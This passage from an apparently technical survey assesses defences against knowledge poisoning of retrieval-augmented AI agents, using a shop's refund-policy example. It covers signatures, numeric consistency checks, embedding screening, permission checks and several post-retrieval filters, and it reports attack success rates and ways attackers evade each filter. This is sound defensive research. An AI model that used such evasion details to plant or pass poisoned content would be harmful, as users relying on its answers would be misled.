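The limits also have to cover any shared folder from which software copies documents into the corpus, or strict rules for the wiki will achieve little.

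New and edited documents can also wait in quarantine, outside the index, until someone approves them. In the refund example, a reviewer would see the 90-day promise before any customer did. Reviewers need to read the text the software extracted from the document, since the page on their screen may not show an injected instruction. Quarantine also delays legitimate corrections, so the agent may keep quoting an old policy while the new one waits for approval.

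Someone could change a document after it is approved, but a digital signature reveals the change. The policy team's software computes the signature from the exact text and a secret key. The indexing software then checks it with the matching public key, and the check fails if a single character has changed. The signatures also give the shop a record of where each document came from. If each chunk keeps a link to that record, the shop can later find and remove copies of a bad document.

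A signature shows where a document came from, but the operator still has to decide how much weight each source deserves. Anyone can title a forum post "Official refund policy" or type "Legal department" into a file's author field, so a system that trusts such labels lets uploaders decide how much their own documents are trusted. The shop could rank the policy page first, the FAQ second and the forum last, regardless of their titles or author fields.

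### When a trusted editor is the attacker

These controls all rely on authorised people writing true things. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, considers what happens when they don't, using US government assistants that answer questions about tax and benefits, where one wrong figure can cost a citizen money. Software companies sign their updates so that customers can reject forged ones, and RAGShield similarly rejects any document without a valid signature. But an insider with a valid key can change a figure and sign the result. Patil points out that checking only signatures is no safer against this attack than having no defence.

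RAGShield therefore also checks the numbers. When a document arrives, the software finds dollar amounts and percentages and works out what each one refers to, using 120 patterns for subjects such as tax deductions and Medicare premiums. It keeps these claims in a registry. For each new claim, it looks up the same item in other sources and calculates

consistency = (other sources that give the same value) / (other sources that give any value)

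A result above 0.8 counts as verified, a result of 0 as suspicious, and anything in between as disputed. If only one other source covers the item and it disagrees, the claim counts as suspicious. RAGShield repeats the check when a passage is retrieved, and replaces a disputed or suspicious passage with one from the most trusted source that gives the agreed value.

Suppose the shop built something similar for refund periods. The policy page, the FAQ and the terms of sale all list 30 days, so a document that lists 90 would have a consistency of 0 out of 3, and the software would block it. If the shop really did extend its refund period to 60 days, the first document to list the new period would also match none of the others, and the software would block it too.

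RAGShield partly handles this with a calendar of expected changes. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, announces new figures in October or November, and they take effect in January, so a change in May is suspicious. A shop that changes its policy at irregular times would need a person to approve each change and update the registry.

Patil maps these checks to three controls in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Comparing claims falls under information integrity, recording sources falls under non-repudiation (proof of who did what), and the calendar falls under configuration change control. All three apply to information systems in general, so an agency that follows the catalogue may already have some of the procedures it needs.

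### How well RAGShield worked

Patil tested RAGShield on 2,742 passages from five IRS publications. The software found 199 distinct numerical claims, 86 of which appeared in at least two passages. Patil altered each of those 86 claims in five ways, with changes as small as one dollar, to produce 430 false passages. RAGShield caught all 430, while a comparison method that used only embeddings missed 81.6%.

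The perfect score applies only to claims the registry could check. The other 113 claims, more than half of the total, appeared in only one passage, and Patil left them out of the attacks. If an insider edits the only page that states a figure, RAGShield has nothing to compare it with. The registry also held the correct values before the attacks began. In a smaller test with three simulated sources, detection was 83.3% when all three were correct and 45.8% when all three already held the false value. Once false sources outnumber true ones, the system may flag the correct figure.

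An adaptive attacker would also do better. Patil tried seven ways of presenting a false number so the software would miss it, and three of them worked every time. Overall, 43 of 139 attempts got through. Patil argues, plausibly, that such numbers would also be harder for a language model to use, but the paper does not measure how often a model repeats them.

Evidence on false alarms is limited. RAGShield flagged none of 100 clean passages, but these came from a general encyclopedia and contained no government figures, so it had nothing to check. A better test would use honest documents full of numbers. On 12 government-style passages, about one in six of the claims RAGShield extracted was spurious. In one case, it extracted the total of two pension contribution limits as well as the limits themselves. A mistake like that could make a correct document look suspicious.

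RAGShield also covers only numbers. An authorised editor could change "customers must return lamps unused" to "customers may return used lamps", and neither the signature nor the registry would reveal it. Requiring a second person's approval might catch the change, if that person knows the policy and reads carefully.

### Screening documents by their embeddings

A company that takes in thousands of documents can't have people read them all closely, so several research groups have tried to screen documents automatically before indexing. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on RAG defences, lists filters that look for unnatural wording, unusual embeddings, suspicious similarity between documents, or hub documents, which a system retrieves for many unrelated queries.

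In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a screening method based on embeddings. They first measured how easily planted documents rank highly in medical question answering, testing all 225 combinations of three collections of medical texts, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted content, such as invented diagnoses and personal details. The simulated attacker could add documents to the collection and knew which questions users would ask.

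The planted document reached the top two results on 58 to 100% of questions, depending on the combination. The attacker did not need to know the exact wording, since the rate was still about 80% in most cases when GPT-4 rephrased the questions. These figures cover only the retrieval condition, so they don't show how often a model would have repeated the planted content.

Xian and colleagues found part of the explanation in the clean documents, which were surprisingly far from the questions. With the Contriever retriever, the average angle between a question and the clean documents retrieved for it was about 70 degrees, a cosine similarity of only 0.34. The planted documents were closer to the question, so they easily outranked the clean ones. But this also put them in an unusual position relative to the clean documents, which a detector can look for.

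The length of a document's embedding vector is a poor test because it ignores direction, so documents on unrelated subjects can have vectors of the same length. Xian and colleagues found that vector length separated poisoned from clean documents with Contriever, which gives longer documents longer vectors, but generally not with the other retrievers. The norm filter that did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark also relies on vector length.

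Xian and colleagues instead measure how far a new document lies from a set of documents known to be clean, taking into account how those documents normally vary. The measure is a form of the Mahalanobis distance:

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new document's embedding and μ is the average embedding of the clean set. The matrix Σ describes how widely the clean embeddings spread in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean documents vary little.

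The Mahalanobis score can distinguish between embeddings of the same length. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and across clean documents these are uncorrelated, average 0, and have variances of 9 and 1. A document at (3, 0) scores 3²/9 = 1, and a document at (0, 3) scores 3²/1 = 9. Both vectors have length 3, so a length test would treat them alike. The second has a higher Mahalanobis score because clean documents seldom lie that far from the average in that direction.

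With hundreds of numbers per embedding and a limited set of clean documents, the measured spread is unreliable and the matrix may have no usable inverse. Xian and colleagues therefore blend the measured spread S with an equal spread in every direction:

Σ = (1 − β) S + β (tr(S) / d) I

The trace tr(S) is the total variance, d is the number of dimensions, and I is the identity matrix. The setting β, between 0 and 1, controls the blend, and the researchers chose it by cross-validation.

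The threshold was set at the score that 5% of the known clean documents exceed. At that threshold, the method detected nearly all the poisoned documents in almost every set-up, and more than 95% of those made with PoisonedRAG. If new clean documents resemble the known ones, about 5% of them will also be flagged. A company that adds 1,000 documents a month would then have about 50 unnecessary reviews, which is manageable before indexing.

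But the results depend heavily on the kind of poison. The planted documents stood out because they were unusually close to the questions. A copy of the shop's policy page with 90 in place of 30 would look like any other policy page. In Patil's tests, raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left the embeddings of the old and new passages with a cosine similarity of 0.9998, and the average over 174 such changes was above 0.997 with both embedding models tested. Patil did not test the Mahalanobis distance, but a shift that small leaves very little for it to detect.

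The method also needs a trusted clean set for the questions it protects. An honest forum post might look suspicious beside formal policy documents because customers write differently. Attackers who know about a detector can also be much harder to catch. Liu and colleagues report that adaptive attacks with inside knowledge of the system raised the miss rate of document detectors to as much as 96%.

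### Permission to read

Permission checks limit which documents the agent can retrieve for a particular user. The help desk agent may be able to search staff notes and other customers' orders as well as the refund policy, but it should answer the lamp's owner only from documents she is allowed to see. Similarity search does not check permissions. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested a system that served several organisations without a permission check, and 98 to 100% of test queries retrieved another organisation's data.

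The permissions often exist already but are lost when documents are indexed. Microsoft (2026) reports that search indexes can't interpret the permissions in SharePoint, its document-sharing product, so its engineers had to copy them into the index with each document. Microsoft also warns against giving the indexing application access to every site in an organisation, because this can expose documents by accident.

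Once the index has the permissions, the system can apply them before or after the search. OpenFGA's *rag authorization*, a guide for developers using the OpenFGA permissions tool, describes filtering after the search as the most common approach. The system finds the closest passages, checks each one against the user's permissions, and gives the model only the permitted ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the weakest of three approaches. The database has already released the forbidden text by the time the filter runs, so a single fault in the filter could expose that text to the model. The other two approaches are to store each passage's permissions with it and apply them during the search, and to keep the most sensitive documents in a separate index.

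Namboothiri argues for "authorization-first retrieval", in which permissions determine which documents are searched. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) implements this by keeping documents, embeddings and permissions in one database, so that a single query handles both similarity and access. The table compares how often forbidden material came through in four studies. Liu and colleagues report both the figure for Namboothiri and the 0% for *Securing the Agent*. The last row comes from *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which tested an agent's stored notes.

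| Study | No permission check | Filter after the search | Check before or during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namboothiri | | 86.1% of queries | |
| Budigi and Sirigiri | | 0.2% of queries | 0% |
| *Securing the Agent* | 98–100% of queries | | 0% |
| *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* | 82% of contexts | 0% | 0% |

The figures for filtering after the search range from 0 to 86.1%, probably because the studies count different things. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* counted forbidden notes in the text that reached the model, and a working filter keeps all of them out. Namboothiri's figure may include material that the search fetched but the filter then removed.

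Budigi and Sirigiri's 0.2% leak rate is just two leaks in 1,000 queries, from a simulation of faulty filters. The simulation shows that a small programming error can leak data, but it doesn't measure how common such errors are in real companies.

Filtering after the search can also leave the agent with too little material. If the search returns five passages and the filter removes three, the agent has to answer from two. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* avoided this by fetching up to 20 candidates before filtering, which yielded as much useful material as checking before the search.

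The evidence favours checking permissions before or during the search, mainly because less can go wrong. These checks still depend on correct permission labels, and Liu and colleagues cite a study in which systems leaked when 5 to 10% of labels were wrong. Databases can also have weaknesses of their own. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) used response times and search scores to reconstruct hidden records in widely used products, including PostgreSQL, the database that Budigi and Sirigiri used.

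### Why reading limits don't stop poisoning

Permission checks stop users from reading documents they aren't allowed to see, but they usually don't stop a poisoned document, because it usually isn't secret. Everyone may read the shop's forum, so a post promising 90 days passes every permission check and reaches the lamp's owner. Mu and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker with few privileges can place hidden instructions in a document that anyone may open.

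Limits on what an agent can read contain the damage. If the agent searches with the customer's permissions, a hidden instruction can't make it retrieve another customer's order. A poisoned file in the warehouse team's folder can mislead only people who have access to that folder. These limits protect less when an employee has wide access. In EchoLeak, the employee was entitled to read both the attacker's email and the confidential files, so permission checks could work correctly and still let both into the same context.

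### The open web has no such gate

None of the controls over writing work for live web search. The shop can't approve a page before a stranger publishes it, and few pages have a signature showing who wrote them. Permission checks don't help either, since anyone may read the page.

An operator can restrict the agent to a list of approved websites, but the people who run those sites then decide who can write on them. Xian and colleagues note that an attacker could create a Wikipedia page. They assume an attacker could also add a paper to PubMed, a public index of medical research, although a false paper would normally have to be published first. Even a carefully run site may have a comment section, and a page that was accurate when the operator approved the site can change later.

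The operator could save approved copies of important web pages and index those, which would make quarantine and signatures possible again. The agent would then miss later updates, and agents often search the web to get current information. When the agent searches the live web, any check has to happen after it retrieves the page.

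## Can a poisoned document be recognised from its text and its position among the results?

After a search, the software can check the handful of retrieved passages before the model reads them. This check also works for live web pages. It can compare each passage with the question and the other results, which aren't available when a document is first indexed. However, it must be fast because the user is already waiting.

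Most published filters look for improbable wording, for passages that are suspiciously alike, or for relevance that depends on a few words.

### Improbable wording

Some attacks push a planted text up the ranking by swapping in words that raise its similarity to the question, whether or not they make sense. Parts of the text then read like gibberish. Perplexity measures this by how improbable the text is according to a language model. For a text of n words w₁ to wₙ, it is

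PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability the model gives each word after reading the words before it. If three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely words each time. If the last probability is 0.001 instead, the perplexity is 20. A perplexity filter removes passages whose perplexity is above a threshold.

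Fluent poison written by a language model gets past this filter because language models choose probable words, which gives their text low perplexity. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) used the small model GPT-2 to measure perplexity on Natural Questions. Clean documents scored 143. Texts made by word-swapping scored 989 when the attack targeted one retriever and 5,726 when it targeted another, which would make them easy to catch. But texts that a language model had rewritten to rank highly scored only 74, so they looked more natural than the clean documents. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that the scores of clean and poisoned texts overlap considerably. This probably explains why the perplexity filter made almost no difference in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

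Perplexity is also an average over the whole passage, so a few strange words in a long text barely change it. Two newer filters examine parts of the passage instead.

GMTP, short for gradient-based masked token probability, tests the words that matter most to the ranking. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, reason that words inserted to raise the similarity score are the ones most likely to look out of place. The filter handles each retrieved passage in four steps:

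1. It calculates how strongly each token affects the similarity score, using the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if the token's embedding changed slightly.
2. It selects up to ten tokens with the largest gradients.
3. It hides each of these in turn and uses BERT, a small language model trained to fill gaps, to estimate the probability of the original token.
4. It averages the five lowest probabilities and removes the passage if the result is below a threshold.

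Kim and colleagues set the threshold at a tenth of the average score for known relevant documents. On Natural Questions, the average score was about 29% for relevant documents and 0.02% for PoisonedRAG's texts.

GMTP was tested on 200 questions from each of three datasets. Against a version of PoisonedRAG that swaps words in its documents to improve their ranking, it cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 80% with no defence to 3.5%. An ordinary perplexity filter also caught almost all of these documents. But between 38% and 79% of the documents from AdvDecoding, an attack designed to produce more natural wording, got past the perplexity filter, depending on the dataset, while GMTP removed them all.

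GMTP took about 20% less time than the perplexity filter, but it needs the embedding model's gradients, which a company that buys embeddings from an online service usually can't get. GMTP also removed some useful documents. Even without an attack, a standard measure of ranking quality fell by roughly a quarter to a third on MS-MARCO. Kim and colleagues point out that relevant documents can contain rare but important words. A lamp's model number would be an example.

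They also acknowledge that GMTP may miss false information written naturally, which they did not test. For example, if the shop's forum contains the sentence "customers have 90 days to return anything", "90" is a likely word in that position, so GMTP may not flag it. They add that an attacker could not be sure that such a text would be retrieved, but plainly written false passages often reached the top ten in Korn's experiment.

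RAGuard, which Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, compares the two halves of a passage. (An unrelated system has the same name.) The idea is that poisoned texts tend to be uneven, with one part much less fluent than the other. RAGuard retrieves 15 passages instead of five, splits each in two, and calculates f, the logarithm of perplexity, for each half. It removes a passage if any of these is true:

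- The difference f(first half) − f(second half) is unusually high or low.
- The larger of the two values is unusually high.
- The passage's similarity to the question is unusually high.

The limits come from 1,000 texts sampled from the database. A value counts as unusual if it falls in the top or bottom 2.5% for the difference, or in the top 2.5% for either of the other two measures. The two rules on wording should therefore flag at most 7.5% of ordinary texts.

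Against PoisonedRAG on the three main datasets, RAGuard missed 4 to 8% of poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 3 to 10% of clean ones. Measuring perplexity over the whole passage did far worse in the same tests. On Natural Questions, it missed 41% of poisoned texts and flagged 70% of clean ones, so it was more likely to flag a clean text than a poisoned one. The GMTP experiment gave a very different result, which suggests that the choice of threshold and test set matters a great deal.

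RAGuard's similarity rule is hard to interpret. The top 15 passages out of 2.7 million are all closer to the question than almost any random text, so a limit based on random texts' similarity to that question would flag them all. The reported false-positive rates are much too low for that, so Cheng and colleagues presumably set the limit another way. The details would matter to the shop because a legitimate FAQ entry may repeat the customer's question almost word for word, and the rule could flag it.

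Cheng and colleagues also derive a guaranteed minimum for answer accuracy. With five passages, however, this minimum is never more than about 3%, so the case for RAGuard depends on its measured results.

### Passages that are too alike

An attacker who wants to fill the top five results has to plant several texts that make the same false claim, and often uses one language model to write them all. Such texts can be extremely similar. In tests of the filter RAGDefender on MS-MARCO, planted passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.976 to one another, compared with 0.309 for clean passages (Kim, Lee and Koo, *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, 2025). Filters can look for this similarity even if each text reads well.

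TrustRAG first divides the retrieved passages into two groups with K-means, a method that puts each item in the group whose average is closest. It then checks how alike the passages in a group are, using their embeddings and ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. The ROUGE-L check is meant to protect clean passages that end up in a group with a single poisoned one. Finally, the language model compares the remaining passages with what it learned in training.

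Zhou and colleagues report results for the grouping step alone as well as for the full system. The table gives attack success rates for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with five passages retrieved and Llama 3.1 8B as the language model.

| Passages planted per question | No defence | Grouping only | Full TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
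| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Grouping works well against two or more planted passages but poorly against one, because a single passage has no near-copies to be grouped with. The full system handles a single passage much better because it relies on the model's own knowledge, but that knowledge would be little help with a question about one shop's refund period.

The grouping step also discards clean passages. With the SimCSE embedding model and no attack, it removed 15% to 29% of them, depending on the dataset. Cheng and colleagues measured much higher losses of clean passages in their test of TrustRAG. Grouping alone increased the total answering time by 30% to 40%, and the full system roughly doubled it.

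RAGDefender first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned, then decides which ones they are. For questions that one passage can answer, it makes the estimate in two steps:

1. It splits the passages into two groups by repeatedly merging the most similar ones.
2. It picks the five most important words across the results, using a score that favours words that are frequent in a passage but uncommon elsewhere. If more than half of the passages contain at least three of these words, it takes the larger group's size as the number of poisoned passages, N. Otherwise it takes the smaller group's size.

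To identify the N passages, the software lists the most similar pairs among the results, taking as many pairs as N passages can form (or one pair, if N is 1). Each passage scores

fᵢ = sum of sim(i, j)² over the listed pairs that contain passage i

when the similarities are positive, and RAGDefender removes the N passages with the highest scores.

Suppose someone posts the false 90-day refund period on the shop's forum three times with slightly different wording. The top five results for the lamp question are now these posts (A, B and C), the policy page and the FAQ entry. The similarity is 0.97 between A and B, 0.96 between A and C, and 0.95 between B and C. No other pair of results exceeds 0.6.

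The two groups are the three posts and the two official passages. If at least three passages contain most of the important words, RAGDefender estimates that three are poisoned. Three passages form three pairs, and the three most similar pairs are all between posts.

| Passage | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.97² + 0.96² | 1.86 | Removed |
| Post B | 0.97² + 0.95² | 1.84 | Removed |
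| Post C | 0.96² + 0.95² | 1.82 | Removed |
| Policy page | In none of the pairs | 0 | Kept |
| FAQ entry | In none of the pairs | 0 | Kept |

The agent reads only the official passages and correctly refuses the refund.

Now suppose the shop has copied its 30-day rule from the policy page into the FAQ and the terms of sale, with only small changes. The other two results are a support worker's note and a forum post that falsely promises 90 days. If the three official passages are as alike as the earlier posts were, the calculation is the same, and RAGDefender removes all three, leaving the agent with the note and the false post.

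This result is awkward because legitimate repetition is useful. Extra correct texts greatly weakened the attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, and the shop might have repeated its policy for the same protection. Even one long policy page can produce similar passages, since neighbouring chunks often overlap.

Kim, Lee and Koo's experiments give little evidence about this problem. For each question, their Natural Questions and MS-MARCO test sets had only one clean passage containing the answer, alongside several irrelevant ones. RAGDefender's method for single-passage questions always removes at least one passage, since both groups have at least one member, but in these tests it could usually remove an irrelevant one. Without an attack, it kept the passage containing the answer 97% of the time on Natural Questions.

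RAGDefender cut the attack success rate with Gemini from 89% to 2% when poisoned passages outnumbered clean ones by four to one. It took under 0.8 seconds per question on an ordinary processor, with no extra calls to a language model. When the simulated attacker made the planted passages less alike, attacks on MS-MARCO succeeded only 15% of the time, compared with 97% without a defence. RAGDefender performed much worse in BlendedRAG, one of three other RAG designs in the study, where attacks succeeded 62% of the time on average. Kim, Lee and Koo acknowledge that they have no proof that poisoned passages always form tight groups.

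In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the harm to honest passages. GuardRAG needs no training and no extra calls to a language model. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-duplicates, keeping the highest-ranked copy whenever two passages have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more. If the results contained an exact copy of the refund policy, the agent would therefore still have the policy's text after the duplicate was removed.

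The software then groups the remaining passages, using a distance limit that it calculates afresh for each question. It measures how far each passage is from its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and finds the largest gap between them. The limit is the midpoint of that gap. If this is above a fixed cap, based on typical distances between clean passages, the software leaves the passages ungrouped. For each group with at least three members, it calculates

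suspicion = relevance × log(size + 1) / (average distance from the group's centre + ε)

where relevance is the cosine similarity between the question and the group's centre, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It removes the group with the highest suspicion. A large, compact group that closely matches the question is therefore the most likely to go.

In tests with six language models and five planted passages per question, the basic PoisonedRAG attack succeeded with the defence in place on an average of 4% of HotpotQA questions, 0.8% of Natural Questions and 8% of MS-MARCO. Without a defence, it succeeded against GPT-4o on 30%, 40% and 23% respectively. The whole system took 7.7 seconds per question, faster than two of the three competing defences but much slower than the third, which took 1.6 seconds.

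Jiao and colleagues also tested GuardRAG on unpoisoned passages that resemble one another. With ordinary clean results, GuardRAG removed 11% of passages and the system answered 90% of questions correctly. Adding near-identical copies of correct passages raised the share removed to 27%, but accuracy stayed at 90% because GuardRAG kept one copy. Adding paraphrases raised the share to 36%, and accuracy fell to 72%. In one case GuardRAG removed nine of ten passages about a town in Pennsylvania, including all four that named the right county. The model still answered correctly, presumably from information learned in training.

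The minimum group size is another weakness, because one or two planted passages can never form a removable group by themselves. An adaptive attacker can also make the planted passages more varied. A simulated attacker who used feedback from GuardRAG to choose the passages succeeded on 23% of questions, compared with 6% for a simpler attempt to vary them. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) argues more generally that attackers can optimise poison to avoid detection by filters.

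### Relevance that depends on a few words

Covering up a few words in a document about refunds should not change its topic, but a document that ranks highly only because of inserted words should fall in the ranking when those words lose their influence. Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two ways to test this.

RAGPart splits each document into N fragments and embeds each fragment separately. It then averages the embeddings within each combination of k fragments, which should dilute the effect of a poisoned fragment. With N = 5 and k = 3, each document has ten combined embeddings, so RAGPart can run ten searches and keep the documents that appear most often.

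Pathmanathan and colleagues work out when this should be enough. They assume that one poisoned fragment in a combination is too diluted to matter but two are not. If a document has n poisoned fragments, the number of combinations with at least two of them is

x = C(N, k) − C(N − n, k) − n × C(N − n, k − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The second term counts combinations with no poisoned fragments, and the third counts those with exactly one. A single poisoned document should lose the vote if x is less than half of C(N, k). With five fragments, two of them poisoned, and combinations of three, x = 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, which is below the limit of 5. With three poisoned fragments, x is 7 and the protection fails. So RAGPart is meant for documents in which the poison occupies a small part, and a short forum post could easily be poisoned throughout.

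RAGMask retrieves more passages than it needs, hides one short stretch of each passage at a time, and recalculates the passage's similarity to the question. If the similarity drops sharply, it deletes that stretch. It then reranks the edited passages and keeps the highest-ranked ones. If a passage has 400 tokens and RAGMask hides ten at a time, it has to compute 40 extra embeddings for that passage, or 400 for ten such passages. RAGPart does most of its computation in advance, but it needs several embeddings of every document in the corpus.

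RAGPart and RAGMask were tested on Natural Questions and a financial dataset, with four retrievers and four attacks. Both methods reduced the number of questions for which a planted document was retrieved, including when the planted text was fluent. RAGPart was slightly better at keeping out planted documents, while RAGMask kept more of the useful ones.

However, these tests favoured the methods, because the researchers chose the planted documents at random from texts unrelated to the question, then altered them to rank highly. The documents' place in the results therefore depended on the alterations. A forum post that promises a 90-day refund really is about refunds, so it would probably stay relevant whichever few words were hidden. Pathmanathan and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can catch a document that says the capital of France is Berlin,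 because retrievers encode what a text is about, not what answer it will produce.

FilterRAG, by contrast, does use the likely answer. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to answer the question from each retrieved text separately. The filter uses the small model's output as an early indication of how the main model would respond to that text, and so decides which texts look adversarial. They report performance close to that of the original RAG system, but they designed and tested the method specifically for PoisonedRAG. It also requires an extra model run for every retrieved text.

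### Access, cost and false alarms

An operator choosing among these filters has to consider which parts of the system it controls and what its honest documents look like. A shop with many copies of one policy risks different false alarms than a parts supplier whose pages are full of model numbers. In the table, GuardRAG's entry on honest text comes from a direct test, while most of the others are inferred from how the filters work.

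| Filter | Signal | Access needed | Extra computation | Honest text most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Improbable wording across the passage | Passage text | One run of a small language model per passage | Jargon, part numbers, clumsy writing |
| GMTP | Improbable words that raise the ranking | Gradients of the embedding model | One gradient calculation and up to ten word predictions per passage | Rare names and technical terms |
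| RAGuard | Uneven wording, or very high similarity to the question | Passage text, similarity scores and a sample of the corpus | Two small-model scores for each of 15 passages | Prose followed by a price list; an FAQ entry that repeats the question |
| TrustRAG, grouping only | A tight group with shared wording | Passage text and an embedding model | 30–40% more answering time | Copied policy text |
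| RAGDefender | Passages that resemble one another | Passage text and an embedding model | Under 0.8 seconds on an ordinary processor | Copied policy text and overlapping chunks |
| GuardRAG | A large, compact group close to the question | Ten search results and an embedding model | Embedding and grouping ten passages | Several paraphrases of one fact |
| RAGPart | Relevance that fades when fragments are averaged | Control of the index | Several searches per question and a larger index | A long document with one relevant paragraph |
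| RAGMask | Relevance that depends on a short stretch of text | Passage text and an embedding model | Dozens of embeddings per passage | A passage with one relevant sentence |

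## Do the model's own reactions reveal a poisoned document?

A forum post that says "customers have 90 days to return anything" is hard for a text filter to flag, because the sentence is fluent and is about refunds. Some researchers therefore study how a language model reacts to the retrieved passages, by examining the numbers inside the model as it processes them or how its answer changes when a passage is left out.

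A language model processes text in layers. For each token, a layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer below and computes a new list. The activations at the last token of the prompt can reflect everything before it, including the question and all the retrieved passages.

A poisoned passage might change the model's activations because its false claims contradict the other passages or what the model learned in training. But clean and poisoned passages may also differ in style or length, and a detector trained on activations could pick up those differences instead.

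### Activations of the answering model

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, built a detector in four steps:

1. They attacked a RAG system and recorded the activations for the last token of the prompt, at every layer. They kept cases where accurate passages led to the right answer and cases where poisoned passages led to the attacker's answer.
2. They put the activations on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.
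3. They trained a neural network to turn each set of activations into an embedding, using three examples at a time: an anchor a, an example p of the same kind, and an example n of the other kind.
4. To judge a new answer, the detector finds the closest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

The training in step 3 minimises

L = max( Dist(a, p) − Dist(a, n) + margin, 0 )

The loss is zero when the distance from a to n exceeds the distance from a to p by at least the margin. Reducing this loss during training therefore moves poisoned cases closer to one another and away from the clean ones.

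Tan and colleagues summarise RevPRAG's performance as about 98% detection of poisoned answers with about 1% false positives. Across five models and three datasets, it caught 97.0 to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1 to 7.0% of correct ones. The highest false-positive rates, 6.1% and 7.0%, were for two Llama 2 models on HotpotQA. RevPRAG still caught at least 97% of poisoned answers on HotpotQA when only one of the five passages was poisoned, a case that defeats filters based on grouping similar passages. The check itself takes about two milliseconds.

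RevPRAG checks the answer rather than the individual documents, so it could flag a promised refund as suspicious, but someone at the shop would still have to find the passage responsible. It also needs labelled examples and access to the model's activations, which online services normally don't provide.

In the same experiments, Tan and colleagues compared RevPRAG with a text classifier that examines the retrieved passages. On HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, the classifier caught 95.6% of the poison with a false positive rate of 1.8%, and RevPRAG caught 97.3% with a rate of 1.7%. The small difference makes it harder to tell what the activations contribute. Most of this poison was evidently recognisable from its text, so the test provides little evidence of how well RevPRAG detects poison that isn't.

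RevPRAG also did much worse when another team tested it. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested it on three datasets whose questions require facts from several passages, with two of the five passages poisoned. Its AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.75, where random scoring gives 0.5. Part of the drop may be because their test included attacks that failed to change the answer, whereas Tan and colleagues trained RevPRAG on successful ones. Ren and colleagues were also comparing RevPRAG with their own detector.

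Their detector, D-SCAN, uses attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. It adds up the attention each passage receives, adjusts for length, and converts the totals into shares w₁ to w₅ that sum to 1. One of its main signals is the entropy of those shares:

H = −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ

If attention is split equally among five passages, its entropy is 1.61. If one passage gets a share of 0.8 and the others get 0.05 each, the entropy falls to 0.78. Ren and colleagues found that attention tends to concentrate on poisoned passages, and D-SCAN's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.93. However, Kumar and Sahaym found that the poisoned passages in this test had 119 to 162 words, while the clean ones had exactly 100. Counting words alone would have given a higher AUROC, 0.999. Attention might also concentrate on an honest passage, such as the shop's policy page, if no other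 passage answers the question.

### Activations of a reranker

A company that can't see inside its main language model may still run its own reranker. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) proposes CEG-RAG, which takes its signals from the reranker. The reranker processes the question together with each passage, and its final layer represents the pair as a list of numbers. CEG-RAG passes these lists to a small detector.

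The detector learns from sets of passages labelled only by whether the set contains poison, so people don't have to label every passage. This method is called multiple-instance learning. If sets with a certain kind of passage are usually labelled "poisoned", the detector learns to give that kind of passage a high score. When CEG-RAG classifies a set as poisoned, it removes the high-scoring passages and replaces them with the next ones in the ranking.

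The project's code page, CyberScienceLab's *CEG-RAG*, describes tests that used the PoisonedRAG attack on 2,000 questions from each of three datasets, with five planted passages per question.

| Dataset | Poisoned sets detected | Poisoned passages identified | Attack success after replacement | Correct answers after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 95.1% | 94.0% | 6.3% | 41.1% |
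| HotpotQA | 85.0% | 88.4% | 16.3% | 14.0% |
| MS-MARCO | 98.3% | 97.6% | 11.2% | 50.0% |

Moradi and colleagues report that CEG-RAG reduced attack success by 88.7% on average and describe its false-positive rate as very low. The reductions for each dataset imply a success rate of 100% without the defence, so the test apparently used only questions on which the attack had already worked.

In the last column, however, about 70% of the HotpotQA answers after replacement were neither the attacker's nor correct. Those questions often need facts from two passages, and the replacements may not have supplied both. At the shop, an agent with this problem would no longer promise 90 days but couldn't say what the refund period is.

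It is also unclear whether the detector responds to false content or to the way PoisonedRAG passages are written. Retrievers and rerankers in Wu and colleagues' tests were poor at telling true statements from false ones, so the signal may come from the writing. If so, the detector might miss a false refund period in an ordinary forum post.

### Detection without examples of attacks

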